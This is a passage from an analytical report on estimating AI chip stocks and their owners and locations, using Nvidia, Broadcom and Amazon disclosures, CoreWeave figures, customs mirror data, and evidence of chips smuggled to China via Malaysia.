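| H100e | 11.6 million | 10.7 million |

The totals differ by only 2% because the errors partly cancel, as they did in New Zealand's fuel figures. The Blackwell estimate is 15% too low, and the shortfall in computing capacity is about 7%. The missing Blackwells alone would amount to nearly 1.2 million H100e, about twice what xAI owned at the end of 2025.

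The Hopper figures are a weaker test than they look. Huang also said that the 4 million Hoppers had brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each, whereas Epoch AI's revenue split implies $126 billion. At $25,000 each, that would be about 5 million chips. Epoch AI also took Huang's chip count into account when it raised its Hopper prices for 2024 and 2025, so the model's later agreement with that count is partly a result of the adjustment.

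For Blackwell, average prices would have to be about 15% lower for the model to reach 3 million. Epoch AI suggests that the prices it assumed may be too high, that cheaper versions may have sold better than it assumed, or that it may have credited some Blackwell revenue to Hopper. It chose not to resolve the difference, which is reasonable for a world total. The difference matters more when the estimate is used as a ceiling on declarations, because the model was too low for the product that now dominates sales.

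The same calculation is harder for Nvidia's latest results. Nvidia reported data centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, more than double that of a year earlier. Networking had risen from 16% of data centre revenue in the worked example to 20% by early 2026, according to Moomoo's transcript of an earnings call. Using 16% instead of 20% for the latest quarter would raise the estimate of computing revenue by about $4.3 billion, enough to buy 100,000 B300s.

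Nvidia has started shipping Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, so analysts need a new price to convert revenue into chips. Nvidia (2026) also lists a processor for AI agents and a separate inference chip from Groq among its data centre products, so treating all computing revenue as GPU sales would overstate the number of GPUs. Revenue excludes Nvidia's unsold inventory, which the company valued at $31.6 billion in July 2026.

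AMD sells its AI chips openly, but its accounts are less informative because they combine revenue from AI chips with revenue from ordinary server processors. Epoch AI could only estimate that AMD's AI chips earned between $0.8 billion and $1.3 billion in the second quarter of 2025. The upper figure is over 60% higher than the lower one, before accounting for any uncertainty about prices.

### Google's TPUs

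The TPUs in Google's own data centres have no market price, but Broadcom, which supplies them, reports its revenue from AI chips and networking.

In 2025 Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI products, including around 65%, or $13 billion, from custom chips. Epoch AI attributes about $12 billion of this to Google. In 2024, Broadcom's main custom-chip customers were Google and Meta. Meta had to disclose that it spent about $987 million with Broadcom that year, because Broadcom's chief executive sits on Meta's board. Subtracting that amount gave Epoch AI an estimate of roughly $7 to $7.5 billion for Google.

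To estimate what Google pays per chip, Epoch AI adds up the cost of the parts and allows for Broadcom's gross margin, the share of the price that remains after production costs:

> Price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

The seventh-generation TPU costs about $5,000 to make. At a 60% margin, Broadcom would charge $12,500 for it. Epoch AI considers any margin from 50% to 65% plausible, which puts the price between $10,000 and $14,300. Outside estimates of the price range from $8,000 to $13,000. The sixth-generation v6e costs Google only about $4,100, so the number of chips a given revenue represents depends on which generations Broadcom was making at the time. Epoch AI's information about that comes largely from conversations with experts.

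Broadcom's revenue has since grown very quickly. Pulse 2.0's *Broadcom* reports AI revenue of $16.7 billion for the third quarter of fiscal 2026, up 221% from a year earlier and nearly as much as in the whole of 2025. That quarter ended on 2 August (Broadcom, 2026).

Broadcom's $16.7 billion in AI revenue gives only a loose estimate of how many TPUs Google bought. Networking made up almost 40% of Broadcom's AI revenue in the previous quarter, according to nnewstech (2026), a technology blog. If custom chips made up 60% to 65% of the $16.7 billion, they earned $10.0 to $10.9 billion. HSBC forecast that Google would account for 78% of custom-chip revenue in 2026. That share of the quarter's custom-chip revenue would be $7.8 to $8.5 billion, enough to buy between 530,000 and 860,000 TPUs at Epoch AI's prices for the seventh generation. If half of the money went on chips as cheap as the v6e,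 the number would roughly double, although the cheaper chips are also slower. Broadcom expects AI revenue of $21.7 billion in the following quarter, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*, so any error in this method would then affect many more chips.

Broadcom's direct sales to Anthropic are also hard to convert into chip counts. Anthropic ordered $21 billion of TPUs in late 2025 and early 2026, and Broadcom's chief executive spoke of 1 GW of capacity for Anthropic in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that 1 GW would run about 600,000 seventh-generation chips, but dividing $21 billion by Google's price of $12,000 per chip gives 1.75 million. The orders may cover more than one year's deliveries, or the money may buy complete racks as well as chips. Either way, Google's price can't safely be applied to Anthropic's purchases.

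### Amazon's Trainium

Amazon's supply chain provides even less revenue data for estimating chip numbers. Its engineers do much of the design work themselves, and its outside design partners, Marvell and Alchip, reportedly earn much less from Trainium than Broadcom does from TPUs. SemiAnalysis estimates that a Trainium2 costs Amazon about $4,000, but no supplier publishes a Trainium revenue figure to divide by that cost.

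Epoch AI's figure of 1.4 million Trainium2 chips comes from Amazon's earnings call on 5 February 2026, when the company said that "over 1.4 million" had "landed". The number is therefore a minimum, and "landed" could mean delivered or already running. Some of the chips may also have arrived in the five weeks between the end of 2025 and the call. Epoch AI treats 1.4 million as its best estimate for the end of 2025 and suggests an error of perhaps 10%. At about two-thirds of an H100 each, that is a little over 900,000 H100e.

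The only outside check on Amazon's figure is an estimate by Epoch AI. Epoch used satellite images and company statements to estimate that Amazon's two big sites for Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi, held about 1.03 million Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. It then assumed that these sites held 70% to 85% of the Trainium2 chips Anthropic used, and that Anthropic used 60% to 90% of all Trainium2 chips. This gave a total of 1.9 million chips, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 2.7 million. Amazon's figure is near the bottom of that interval and would mean the two sites held about 74% of all Trainium2 chips.

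Neither source covers all of Amazon's custom chips. Amazon hasn't said how many of the newer Trainium3 chips it has, so Epoch AI leaves them out, and its total may be too low as a result. Estimates of 2024 deliveries of the older Trainium1 and Inferentia chips range from 200,000 to 1 million, but these chips are so much slower that even 1 million would provide only about 20% of Amazon's custom computing capacity.

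### Dividing Nvidia's chips among owners

Custom chips mostly stay with the company that ordered them, but Nvidia has many customers. It regularly discloses how much of its data centre revenue comes from the largest ones. For most of 2025, it said that large cloud providers accounted for about 50%. Epoch AI takes "large cloud providers" to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, and "hyperscalers", another term Nvidia uses, to mean those four plus Meta.

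Financial analysts estimate each company's share of Nvidia's sales. Bloomberg's analysts attributed 19% of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft, 9.3% to Meta, 7.5% to Amazon and 5.6% to Google. Omdia, a research firm, instead estimated the number of chips bought in 2024, at 485,000 for Microsoft and 224,000 for Meta. Epoch AI averages these sources, converts them to shares of data centre revenue, and adjusts the result until it fits Nvidia's disclosures.

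| Company | Share of Nvidia's data centre revenue, 2024 | Share, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 11% | 13% |
| Amazon | 8% | 9% |
| Google | 8% | 9% |
| Oracle | 5% | 7–8% |

The analysts' figures for the first four companies are fairly consistent, but most are for 2024. The 2025 column is Epoch AI's judgement. Only one firm had published an estimate for Oracle.

Nvidia's customer categories can also change. Nvidia (2026) introduced a "Hyperscale" category for public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies. Its first table of past results under the new categories showed hyperscale revenue of $33.8 billion for the quarter to January 2026, or 54% of the data centre total. Three months later, Nvidia moved one unnamed customer into the category because the customer's business model had changed. The revised table shows $42.2 billion for the same quarter, or 68%.

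Over the full year to January 2026, the change moved $18 billion into the hyperscale category and raised its share from 55% to 64%. An analyst who assumed "hyperscale" meant the usual five companies would therefore credit them with many chips that belong to others. The revised category made up 56% of data centre revenue in the latest quarter, based on figures in secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

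### Capital spending as a plausibility test

Big technology companies publish their capital expenditure, the money they spend on long-lived assets such as buildings and equipment. They don't say how much of it they spend on AI chips, but the total shows whether they could have afforded the chips an analyst assigns to them.

Meta's capital expenditure was $72 billion in 2025. Nvidia's data centre revenue was $194 billion in the year to January 2026. If Meta accounted for 11% of that revenue, it spent about $21 billion on Nvidia's products, or 30% of its capital expenditure. Epoch AI found that this was slightly lower than the 2024 percentage, which made little sense when AI was driving Meta's spending. It therefore raised its estimate of Meta's share of Nvidia's revenue to 13%, which is about 35% of Meta's capital expenditure.

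That correction was sensible, but the test allows a wide range of shares. A 10% share would mean that 27% of Meta's capital spending went to Nvidia, and a 16% share would mean 43%. Neither figure is absurd. A more detailed model, also from Epoch AI, puts Meta back at 11% and Microsoft at 18%. The test is even less informative for Google and Amazon, which spend heavily on their own chips, and Amazon's capital spending also includes warehouses.

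Capital spending is better for exposing impossible claims. The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 GB200s for a data centre in Abilene, Texas. Each chip cost less than $50,000 including networking, so 400,000 should have cost no more than about $20 billion. Oracle's total capital expenditure was about $35 billion in the four quarters to November 2025, so it could not have spent $40 billion on that order in that time.

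### The correction for bulk discounts

An owner's share of revenue isn't quite its share of chips, because the largest customers pay less. SemiAnalysis reports that hyperscalers get servers for 5% to 10% less than smaller cloud companies do. To correct for this, let *p* be the full price, *d* the discount and *h* the hyperscalers' share of the market. The average price across all customers is:

> Average price = h × p(1 − d) + (1 − h) × p = p(1 − hd)

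A hyperscaler pays p(1 − d). Dividing the average price by this gives the number of chips it receives for every one that its spending would buy at the average price:

> Correction = (1 − hd) ÷ (1 − d)

With *h* at 50%, a 5% discount gives 0.975 ÷ 0.95 = 1.026, and a 10% discount gives 0.95 ÷ 0.90 = 1.056. The correction therefore adds about 3% to 6% to a hyperscaler's chip count.

Suppose Nvidia sells a million chips at a full price of $40,000, and hyperscalers buy half of them at a 10% discount. The average price is $38,000 and total revenue is $38 billion. A hyperscaler that accounts for a fifth of that revenue has spent $7.6 billion, which would buy 200,000 chips at the average price but bought about 211,000 at the discounted price of $36,000. The world total stays the same, so the smaller customers must have received fewer chips than the average price implies.

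In this derivation, *h* is a share of chips, but Nvidia discloses a share of revenue. Using the revenue share properly would lower the upper correction from 5.6% to 5.3%, a trivial change compared with the uncertainty about each company's share.

### CoreWeave as a test case

CoreWeave is the largest "neocloud", a cloud company that specialises in renting out AI chips. It is a good test case because it disclosed how many GPUs it was running and how much power capacity it had when it prepared to go public in 2025.

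CoreWeave grew from 53,000 GPUs and 70 MW at the end of 2023 to 250,000 GPUs and 360 MW at the end of 2024. It therefore added 197,000 GPUs and 290 MW, or 1,472 watts per added GPU. Nearly all of the added GPUs must have been Hoppers, since Blackwell had barely gone on sale. This wattage is about 1% above the figure that Epoch AI used for Hoppers when it converted OpenAI's gigawatts, which is good support for that figure.

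For 2025, CoreWeave disclosed only power, which rose to 850 MW. Epoch AI converts the extra 490 MW as follows:

1. It assumes that CoreWeave bought the same mix of chips as Nvidia's other customers outside China, after a delay that shrank from a full quarter to about five weeks during the year.
2. It divides the power by 1,472 watts for each Hopper, 2,080 for each B200 and 2,258 for each B300. This gives about 247,000 new GPUs, worth roughly 532,000 H100e.
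3. It adds the 249,000 or so older Hoppers.

The total is about 497,000 GPUs, or 781,000 H100e, deployed at the end of 2025. Chips that CoreWeave had bought but not yet switched on would raise this to about 852,000.

The 90% interval for the deployed chips, 758,000 to 805,000, is probably too narrow. It allows for errors in Nvidia's overall sales mix, the delay and the power per Blackwell, but not for the possibility that CoreWeave bought a different mix from other customers. If all 490 MW had powered B200s, the total would be about 845,000 H100e. With B300s alone, it would be just under 800,000.

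Epoch AI checks the estimate against CoreWeave's revenue. If Hoppers rented for $2 an hour and Blackwells for $3, and customers used 80% of the available hours, the estimated fleet would have earned $4.93 billion in 2025, close to the $5.1 billion CoreWeave reported. Usage of 83% instead of 80% would explain the difference, so the check can't distinguish a small error in the chip count from a small error in the assumed usage.

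The test also provides little evidence about the newest chips. More than half of the 2025 capacity arrived in the last three months, too late to earn much rent. Those chips make up over a third of the estimated H100e but only about 6% of the expected revenue, so CoreWeave could have installed far fewer of them without visibly failing the test.

The second check uses a separate site. Epoch AI estimates that the Abilene data centre, which Oracle fills with chips for OpenAI, had 590 MW of capacity for computing equipment and about 510,000 H100e in March 2026, or about 864 H100e per megawatt. At that ratio, CoreWeave's 850 MW would support about 734,000 H100e, which is 6% below the main estimate.

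This agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because Abilene uses Blackwells, while over 40% of CoreWeave's power capacity dates from the Hopper years, and Hoppers provide less computing per megawatt. A fairer comparison applies Abilene's ratio only to the 490 MW that CoreWeave added in 2025, which gives 423,000 H100e. Adding the older Hoppers brings the total to about 672,000, or 14% below Epoch AI's estimate. The gap may exist because Abilene had power ready for chips that Oracle hadn't yet installed, or because Epoch AI assumes too little power per Blackwell. In the second case, Epoch AI's power-based estimate for OpenAI would also be too high.

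### The chips without a named owner

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers hold around 60% of Nvidia's computing capacity, slightly more than their share of its revenue, because they get discounts and don't buy the slower chips made for China. xAI, CoreWeave and Chinese buyers hold some of the rest, leaving roughly a quarter of the total that Epoch AI can't assign to specific owners. Based on its counts of Hoppers and Blackwells, this unassigned capacity was about 2.7 million H100e in October 2025, around five times xAI's fleet at the end of the year.

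Dozens of smaller neoclouds probably own most of it. Another part belongs to projects meant to give countries outside the United States their own capacity. Nvidia calls these projects "sovereign AI", and they provided 15% of its data centre revenue in 2025. Governments promote them, but companies usually own the hardware. Many of those companies are neoclouds, so adding the two categories together would count some chips twice. A few other owners have disclosed their holdings, such as Tesla, which told investors it had 120,000 H100e for training in September 2025.

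Nvidia's sales records also make it harder to tell who owns the chips, because the first customer is often a distributor or a server assembler such as Dell or Supermicro. If an assembler is holding 50,000 chips at the end of December for delivery to Microsoft in February, Nvidia's accounts show a completed sale, and its customer breakdown may already credit the chips to Microsoft.

Nvidia has to estimate who its final customers are, and says it uses purchase orders, product specifications, internal sales data and other sources to do so. In its latest annual report, Nvidia attributed about 20% of revenue to customers headquartered in Taiwan, and estimated that 76% of those customers' data centre purchases were for final customers in the United States and Europe. Outsiders can't repeat that calculation, so the statement that half of revenue comes from the largest cloud providers also depends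 partly on Nvidia's own tracking of its resellers' orders.

Financing makes ownership even harder to establish. Nvidia has announced partnerships with investment firms such as Apollo and BlackRock that aim to raise over $500 billion for AI infrastructure. Investors with legal title to the chips could then count them, as could the cloud company that operates them and the developer that rents them.

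Estrada (2026), in *With Jensen Huang back as CEO*, reports that Nvidia has also helped AI startups borrow money to buy its chips, and that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is investigating its accounting. The investigation's focus is unclear, and it may find nothing wrong. The loans alone don't invalidate the count, because a chip bought with a guaranteed loan is still a real chip. But if Nvidia recorded sales too early, the count would be wrong, because the revenue would include chips that customers hadn't yet received.

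The accounts also don't reliably show which country the chips are in. In July 2025, Nvidia attributed $10.2 billion of quarterly revenue, or 22%, to Singapore because it had sent the bills there. In its next quarterly filing, it grouped customers by the location of their headquarters instead. According to EconoTimes' *Former SEC Lawyer Challenges Huang Over Nvidia's Singapore Filing* (2026), the former SEC lawyer John Reed Stark objected that the newer figures don't show where the chips were shipped. The older figures didn't show this either, since a company can pay for servers in Singapore and have them delivered somewhere else.

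## Customs records: where the chips were shipped

Customs offices record which borders AI chips cross, and an analyst needs that information to fill in the imports and exports in a national chip balance. Vendors' accounts show, at best, who paid for the chips.

When goods cross a border, the exporter or importer files a declaration giving a product code, a value, the country where the goods were made, and the country they are going to or coming from. Many declarations also give the weight or number of items. Customs offices add up the declarations and publish monthly totals for each product and trading partner, usually without company names.

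Emissions inventories also use customs records for fuel imports and exports. These records work well for coal because its customs category contains little else, and a tonne of coal holds a fairly predictable amount of carbon. But no customs category contains only AI chips, and the published totals don't separate H20s from B300s.

### Product codes

Nearly all countries classify goods with Harmonized System codes, whose first six digits mean the same thing everywhere. AI chips can fall under at least four of these codes, depending on their stage of assembly.

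| Code | Category | AI hardware it can contain | What else it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8542.31 | Processors and controllers | Bare chips | Processors for phones, PCs and cars |
| 8473.30 | Computer parts and accessories | Boards carrying AI chips | Other circuit boards and computer cases |
| 8471.80 | Other computer units | Accelerator cards | Graphics cards for gaming |
| 8471.50 | Processing units | Servers | Ordinary servers and desktop computers |

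The customs code for bare chips is the least useful. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows*, an analysis from a trade-data website, puts world imports under this code at $356 billion in 2022 and $304 billion in 2023. OEC attributes the 15% fall to an inventory correction. AI chip sales grew severalfold that year but were too small a part of the total to prevent the decline.

*The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom*, a February 2026 research note from the US Federal Reserve, measures AI trade with the other three codes. World imports under these codes rose from $249 billion in 2023 to $393 billion in 2024, and reached $322 billion in the first seven months of 2025. According to the note, this measure can be too low because some AI hardware is shipped under other codes, or too high because the three codes include equipment unrelated to AI.

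One way to exclude ordinary equipment is to subtract the average monthly imports of 2022 and 2023, which were $22 billion. Imports in July 2025 were $49.8 billion, so AI hardware might account for the extra $28 billion. Nvidia's data centre revenue in the following quarter was about $17 billion a month. The gap may arise partly because other vendors sell AI chips, a server costs more than the chips inside it, and some hardware crosses two borders on its way to a data centre and is counted twice.

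Other published totals for "AI trade" are even broader. Allianz Trade, a credit insurer, counted $3.8 trillion of "AI-enabling" exports in 2025, according to Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds*. That total is about seven times the annual rate of trade under the Federal Reserve's three codes, and an analyst couldn't use it to count chips.

### Chips inside other goods

Customs offices classify a finished product as a whole, so a chip inside a server disappears from the chip statistics. Miller (2025), in *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, estimates how much this hides for US imports of chips of all kinds:

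1. World chip sales were $627 billion in 2024. The United States used about 25% of these chips, worth $156 billion.
2. American factories made about $68 billion of chips.
3. The United States recorded $40 billion of chip imports.
4. The remaining $48 billion, which Miller rounds to about $50 billion, must have entered the country inside phones, computers, cars and other goods.

The result is rough because the 25% depends on the assumption that a country's chip use is proportional to the size of its economy. The hidden share is probably larger for AI chips, since most reach the United States on boards or in servers.

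An analyst can count these chips by including the codes for boards and servers, but may then count some of them twice. If Taiwan sends boards to Mexico and a Mexican factory sends the finished servers to Texas, both Mexico and the United States record an import. Mexico's imports under the Federal Reserve's three codes rose from $1.4 billion in May 2024 to $4.4 billion in May 2025.

Miller describes a similar loop for ordinary chips, which American factories make, send to countries such as Malaysia for packaging, and then import again. An analyst drawing up a chip balance would count these chips as both production and imports unless they counted only finished chips.

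### Following chips out of Taiwan

Epoch AI reduced these problems by starting with exports from Taiwan. Its AI Chip Imports explorer, which Lucio Melito and Isabel Juniewicz introduced in October 2026, uses customs records to estimate how much AI compute each country has acquired. According to 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report, the method relies on nearly all advanced AI chips being packaged in Taiwan. Almost every such chip that reaches another country must therefore leave Taiwan first, so Taiwan's export records cover most of the supply. The main exception is chips that China makes for itself, which Epoch AI includes by adding data on domestic production.

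Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. It reports that the US share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, and that China had about 18% of the world's AI chips by number. The average AI chip in China therefore has only about half the computing capacity of the average chip elsewhere.

Trade values give very different shares. Under the Federal Reserve's three codes, the United States accounted for 40% of world imports in the first seven months of 2025, and China and Hong Kong for 25%. Ordinary computers explain some of the difference, but China also pays far more for the same computing capacity. Chinese buyers imported almost $18 billion of Nvidia's H20s, with a total capacity of around 220,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). That is about $82,000 per H100e,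 compared with $15,000 to $17,000 for Blackwell chips at the prices Epoch AI assumes. Converting the H20 imports at the Blackwell rate would overestimate their capacity about fivefold.

Taiwan's export records give the chips' next destination, which may be a server factory in Mexico or Malaysia rather than a data centre. An analyst then has to follow the chips through other countries' records. Taiwan's records will also be less useful if more packaging moves elsewhere, as may have begun with Amkor's reported work on H200s.

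Customs records don't cover chips that never leave the country where they were made, and this gap matters more for China every year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reported in April 2026 that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing capacity there. Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had about 2 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 10% of the world's stock. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025. If Huawei made only 200,000, as the US Commerce Department estimated, China's share would be about 8%.

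### Location, ownership and billing

Epoch AI also estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. This is close to the 72% located in the United States according to customs records, but only by coincidence. The 71% leaves out other American owners, and adding just xAI and CoreWeave would raise it to about 78%. It also includes chips abroad, such as those Microsoft installs in Malaysia.

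The six-point gap between 78% and 72% is only a rough guide to how much American-owned hardware is in other countries. Foreign companies own some of the chips in the United States, and the customs figure includes chips that arrived in 2026. Neither measure shows who uses the chips, because most frontier developers, according to Epoch AI, don't own the ones they use.

The address on an invoice can mislead an analyst about where chips are and who owns them. Nvidia billed $10.2 billion to Singapore in one quarter of 2025. If all of that had been spent on Blackwells at $40,000 each, it would have bought about 255,000 chips, or 645,000 H100e. An analyst who counted them as imports to Singapore would have credited the country with slightly more computing capacity from that quarter alone than xAI owned at the end of the year. Singapore's import statistics would not have included servers shipped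 directly from Taiwan to a data centre in another country.

Customs data on chipmaking machines has the same problem. KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia* reports that the three largest American toolmakers earned nearly $19 billion from China in fiscal 2025, well above what customs data by shipment origin implied. Many of their machines came from Malaysia or Singapore. Charles Shi, an analyst at the investment bank Needham, attributes the growth in China's imports from Southeast Asia mainly to American toolmakers expanding their factories there.

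### Mirror data

The exporting and importing countries each record the same trade, and statisticians call the two sets of figures mirror data. Comparing them is the closest equivalent in customs statistics to comparing the reference and sectoral approaches, and here too the figures often differ even when both countries report honestly.

The Federal Reserve's note includes both sides of the trade between Taiwan and the United States. These are the totals for 2024, in billions of dollars:

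| Code | Exports recorded by Taiwan | Imports recorded by the US |
|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 (processing units) | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| 8471.80 (other units) | 31.8 | 6.7 |
| 8473.30 (parts) | 6.8 | 25.0 |
| Total | 54.5 | 47.6 |

The figures for processing units match almost exactly. For the other two codes they differ by a factor of about four or five, in opposite directions. The most likely reason is that Taiwanese exporters file many boards as computer units while American importers file the same boards as parts. Under 8471.80 alone, almost four-fifths of the hardware in Taiwan's export records is missing from American import records. When all three codes are added together, the gap falls to 13%, and it was 3% in the first seven months of 2025.

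Timing causes smaller mismatches. In December 2024, Taiwan recorded $1.97 billion of exports to the United States under code 8471.50, while the United States recorded $1.13 billion of imports. In January, US imports were higher, at $0.98 billion against $0.59 billion of Taiwanese exports. Some servers probably left Taiwan in 2024 and arrived in 2025.

Most countries also value exports without international freight and insurance but include both in the value of imports, which usually makes the importer's figure a little higher. For servers that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars each, the difference should be no more than a few percent. It can't explain the 2024 gap between Taiwan's and the United States' figures, because the exporter's figure was higher.

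Trade through hubs can cause much larger mismatches. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record the last destination they know of. If a Malaysian factory sells a server to a dealer in Hong Kong, who sends it on to Shenzhen, Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong and China records an import from Malaysia. Goods that only change planes in a free trade zone might not appear in the hub's trade statistics.

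Trade through Hong Kong also causes double counting. Miller notes that UN data list Hong Kong separately from mainland China, so a chip that goes from one to the other counts as another export. Imports by China and Hong Kong under the Federal Reserve's codes jumped from $8.8 billion in February 2025 to $18.7 billion in March, a month before the United States restricted exports of the H20. Buyers may well have been stocking up, but if the series simply adds the two territories' imports, any server that passed through Hong Kong is counted twice.

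### Malaysia's missing exports

China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, infers that more than $3 billion of chips may have reached China illegally by this route. Saying that the data are consistent with smuggling is a fairly weak claim, and the ordinary causes of mismatched trade records should be considered first.

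Differences in valuation and timing are far too small to explain the gap. Adding 10% for freight and insurance would raise Malaysia's figure by $60 million. China's recorded imports averaged about $160 million a month, so a month's delay at either end of the period would also make little difference.

Routing and classification could explain much more of the mismatch. Malaysia may have recorded some of the servers as exports to Hong Kong, or as computer parts sent to China. An analyst could test this by looking for about $3 billion of extra trade in Malaysia's records of those exports. Finding it in the Hong Kong figures would explain the mismatch but wouldn't show that the trade was legal, because American export controls also apply to Hong Kong. The category also includes ordinary servers, so even if shipments were missing from Malaysia's records, that wouldn't prove they contained restricted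 chips.

The direction of the gap does fit smuggling. In 2025, Malaysia began requiring permits for the export, transit and transshipment of high-performance American AI chips, which gave smugglers a reason to mislead Malaysian customs. The buyer has less reason to mislead Chinese customs because, according to Epoch AI, selling export-controlled chips is legal within China. Smuggled servers could therefore be missing from Malaysia's export records but appear in China's import records, which would produce a gap in the direction seen in the data.

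Malaysian customs officers have caught people mislabelling servers in this way. In June 2026 they seized 72 servers worth 52.9 million ringgit at Kuala Lumpur's airport, which the shippers had declared as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). In October they found another 30, worth about 50 million ringgit ($12.2 million), labelled as electric components. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that officials link the October shipment to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts, including June's.

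The two seizures were worth about $25 million together, less than 1% of the $3.2 billion gap, and they happened after the period the gap covers. The seized goods were also in transit from another Asian country, so they might not have counted as Malaysian exports even if declared correctly. The seizures are good evidence of how smugglers hide servers from customs, but not of how many servers smugglers moved in 2024 and 2025.

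If the whole gap consisted of AI servers, the number of chips would depend on the chip model. At $30,000 for each H100 and its share of the server, $3.2 billion would buy about 107,000 H100e. At $50,000 for each Blackwell, it would buy 64,000 chips, or 162,000 H100e. These amounts are under 1% of the world's stock at the end of 2025 but 5% to 8% of China's. They are also a sixth to a quarter of the 660,000 H100e that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought into China by then through all routes.

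Most of the AI hardware that entered Malaysia probably didn't go to China. TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) cites Taiwanese statistics showing $6.45 billion of "GPU" shipments to Malaysia in the first four months of 2025, compared with $4.88 billion in all of 2024. These figures are somewhat uncertain because TrendForce took them from a post on X and no customs code covers only GPUs. Even so, Malaysia apparently received much more hardware in four months than China recorded buying from Malaysia in two years. The rest could have stayed in Malaysian data centres or gone to other countries.

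Records of individual shipments can narrow the search to one importer. C4ADS (2026), a report from an American research group that traces illicit trade, cites $4.6 billion of Nvidia imports by Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, from 2022 to 2025. According to reporting quoted by Epoch AI, these imports contained at least 136,000 GPUs, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of 86,000 in Megaspeed's equipment. This single-company chip balance leaves a residual of at least 50,000 GPUs. National customs totals could not have revealed it because they don't name importers.

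Malaysia and the United States have since asked for more information. Malaysia will review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports with help from its customs office, according to *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026), published in November. Three days earlier, the United States had introduced licensing requirements for semiconductor shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*. Exporters normally have to name the final user when they apply for a licence, so American officials should get a record of the chips' intended recipient as well as their destination.

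## Diversion: chips that leave the sales and export records

*Diversion* is the movement of chips to a buyer or country other than the one named in sales records, export licences or customs forms. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later, so most of the evidence concerns Nvidia chips smuggled there.

Diversion leaves the world total unchanged, because the foundry still made the chips and the vendor still recorded the sale, but it makes the records wrong about which country has them. Suppose the records show 30,000 chips in Malaysia, but 10,000 of them are in China. The balance is then 10,000 too high for Malaysia and 10,000 too low for China. If both countries declared their stocks honestly, Malaysia would appear to be hiding chips and China would appear to be overstating its stock.

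Three other things are easy to confuse with diversion, and they affect the balance differently:

| | World total | Country totals | Company totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion | Correct | Wrong if the chips cross a border | Wrong |
| Legal resale of used or surplus chips | Correct | Correct if customs records any export | Wrong until someone records the new owner |
| Rental of chips that stay abroad | Correct | Correct for location, wrong for use | Correct for ownership, wrong for use |
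| Exports that leave fewer chips for domestic buyers | Correct | Correct | Correct |

The last row covers the trade-policy concern behind the January 2026 licence rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). In that case every chip goes to its recorded destination, although people sometimes call it diversion too.

For China, diversion could be large enough to change the result of a supply check. According to Epoch AI, the country had acquired the equivalent of roughly 1.2 million H100s through legal imports and domestic production by the end of 2025. The industry ministry's total for that year probably equals about 1.6 million H100s. An analyst who used only the legal records would conclude that China had overstated its capacity by a third. Smuggled chips could easily account for the difference of 400,000, although chips bought before 2022 or errors in the ministry's survey could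 also explain part of it.

### An estimate from missing chips

Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's. Smuggled chips would make up about a fifth of China's computing capacity at the bottom of the interval and more than half at the top.

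Every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and then reach a user in China. Epoch AI therefore made two estimates, one from cases of missing chips outside China and one from the market for restricted chips inside it.

The first estimate starts from twelve cases described by prosecutors or journalists, totaling about 280,000 H100e. In the smallest case, a college student sold six A100s. Two cases account for 90% of the total: servers made by Supermicro (141,000 H100e) and chips imported by Megaspeed (111,000 H100e).

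This simplified version uses the middle of each range that Epoch AI assumes:

1. *Allow for chips that never reached China.* Between half and all of the Supermicro chips arrived, and between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips. The midpoints are 106,000 and 56,000 H100e. The ten smaller cases add 28,000, for a total of 190,000.
2. *Allow for false or exaggerated allegations.* If the reports are 80% accurate, 152,000 remain.
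3. *Divide by the share of smuggling that anyone has detected.* At 25%, the total is 608,000.

Epoch's full simulation gives a median of about 530,000, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The detection rate matters far more than anything else in the calculation. Epoch AI puts it between 10% and 80%, and changing nothing else gives these totals:

| Share of smuggling detected | Chips smuggled to China (H100e) |
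|---|---|
| 10% | 1,520,000 |
| 25% | 608,000 |
| 50% | 304,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

The top and bottom rows are close to the ends of the simulation's interval, so uncertainty about detection could by itself produce nearly all of the interval's width.

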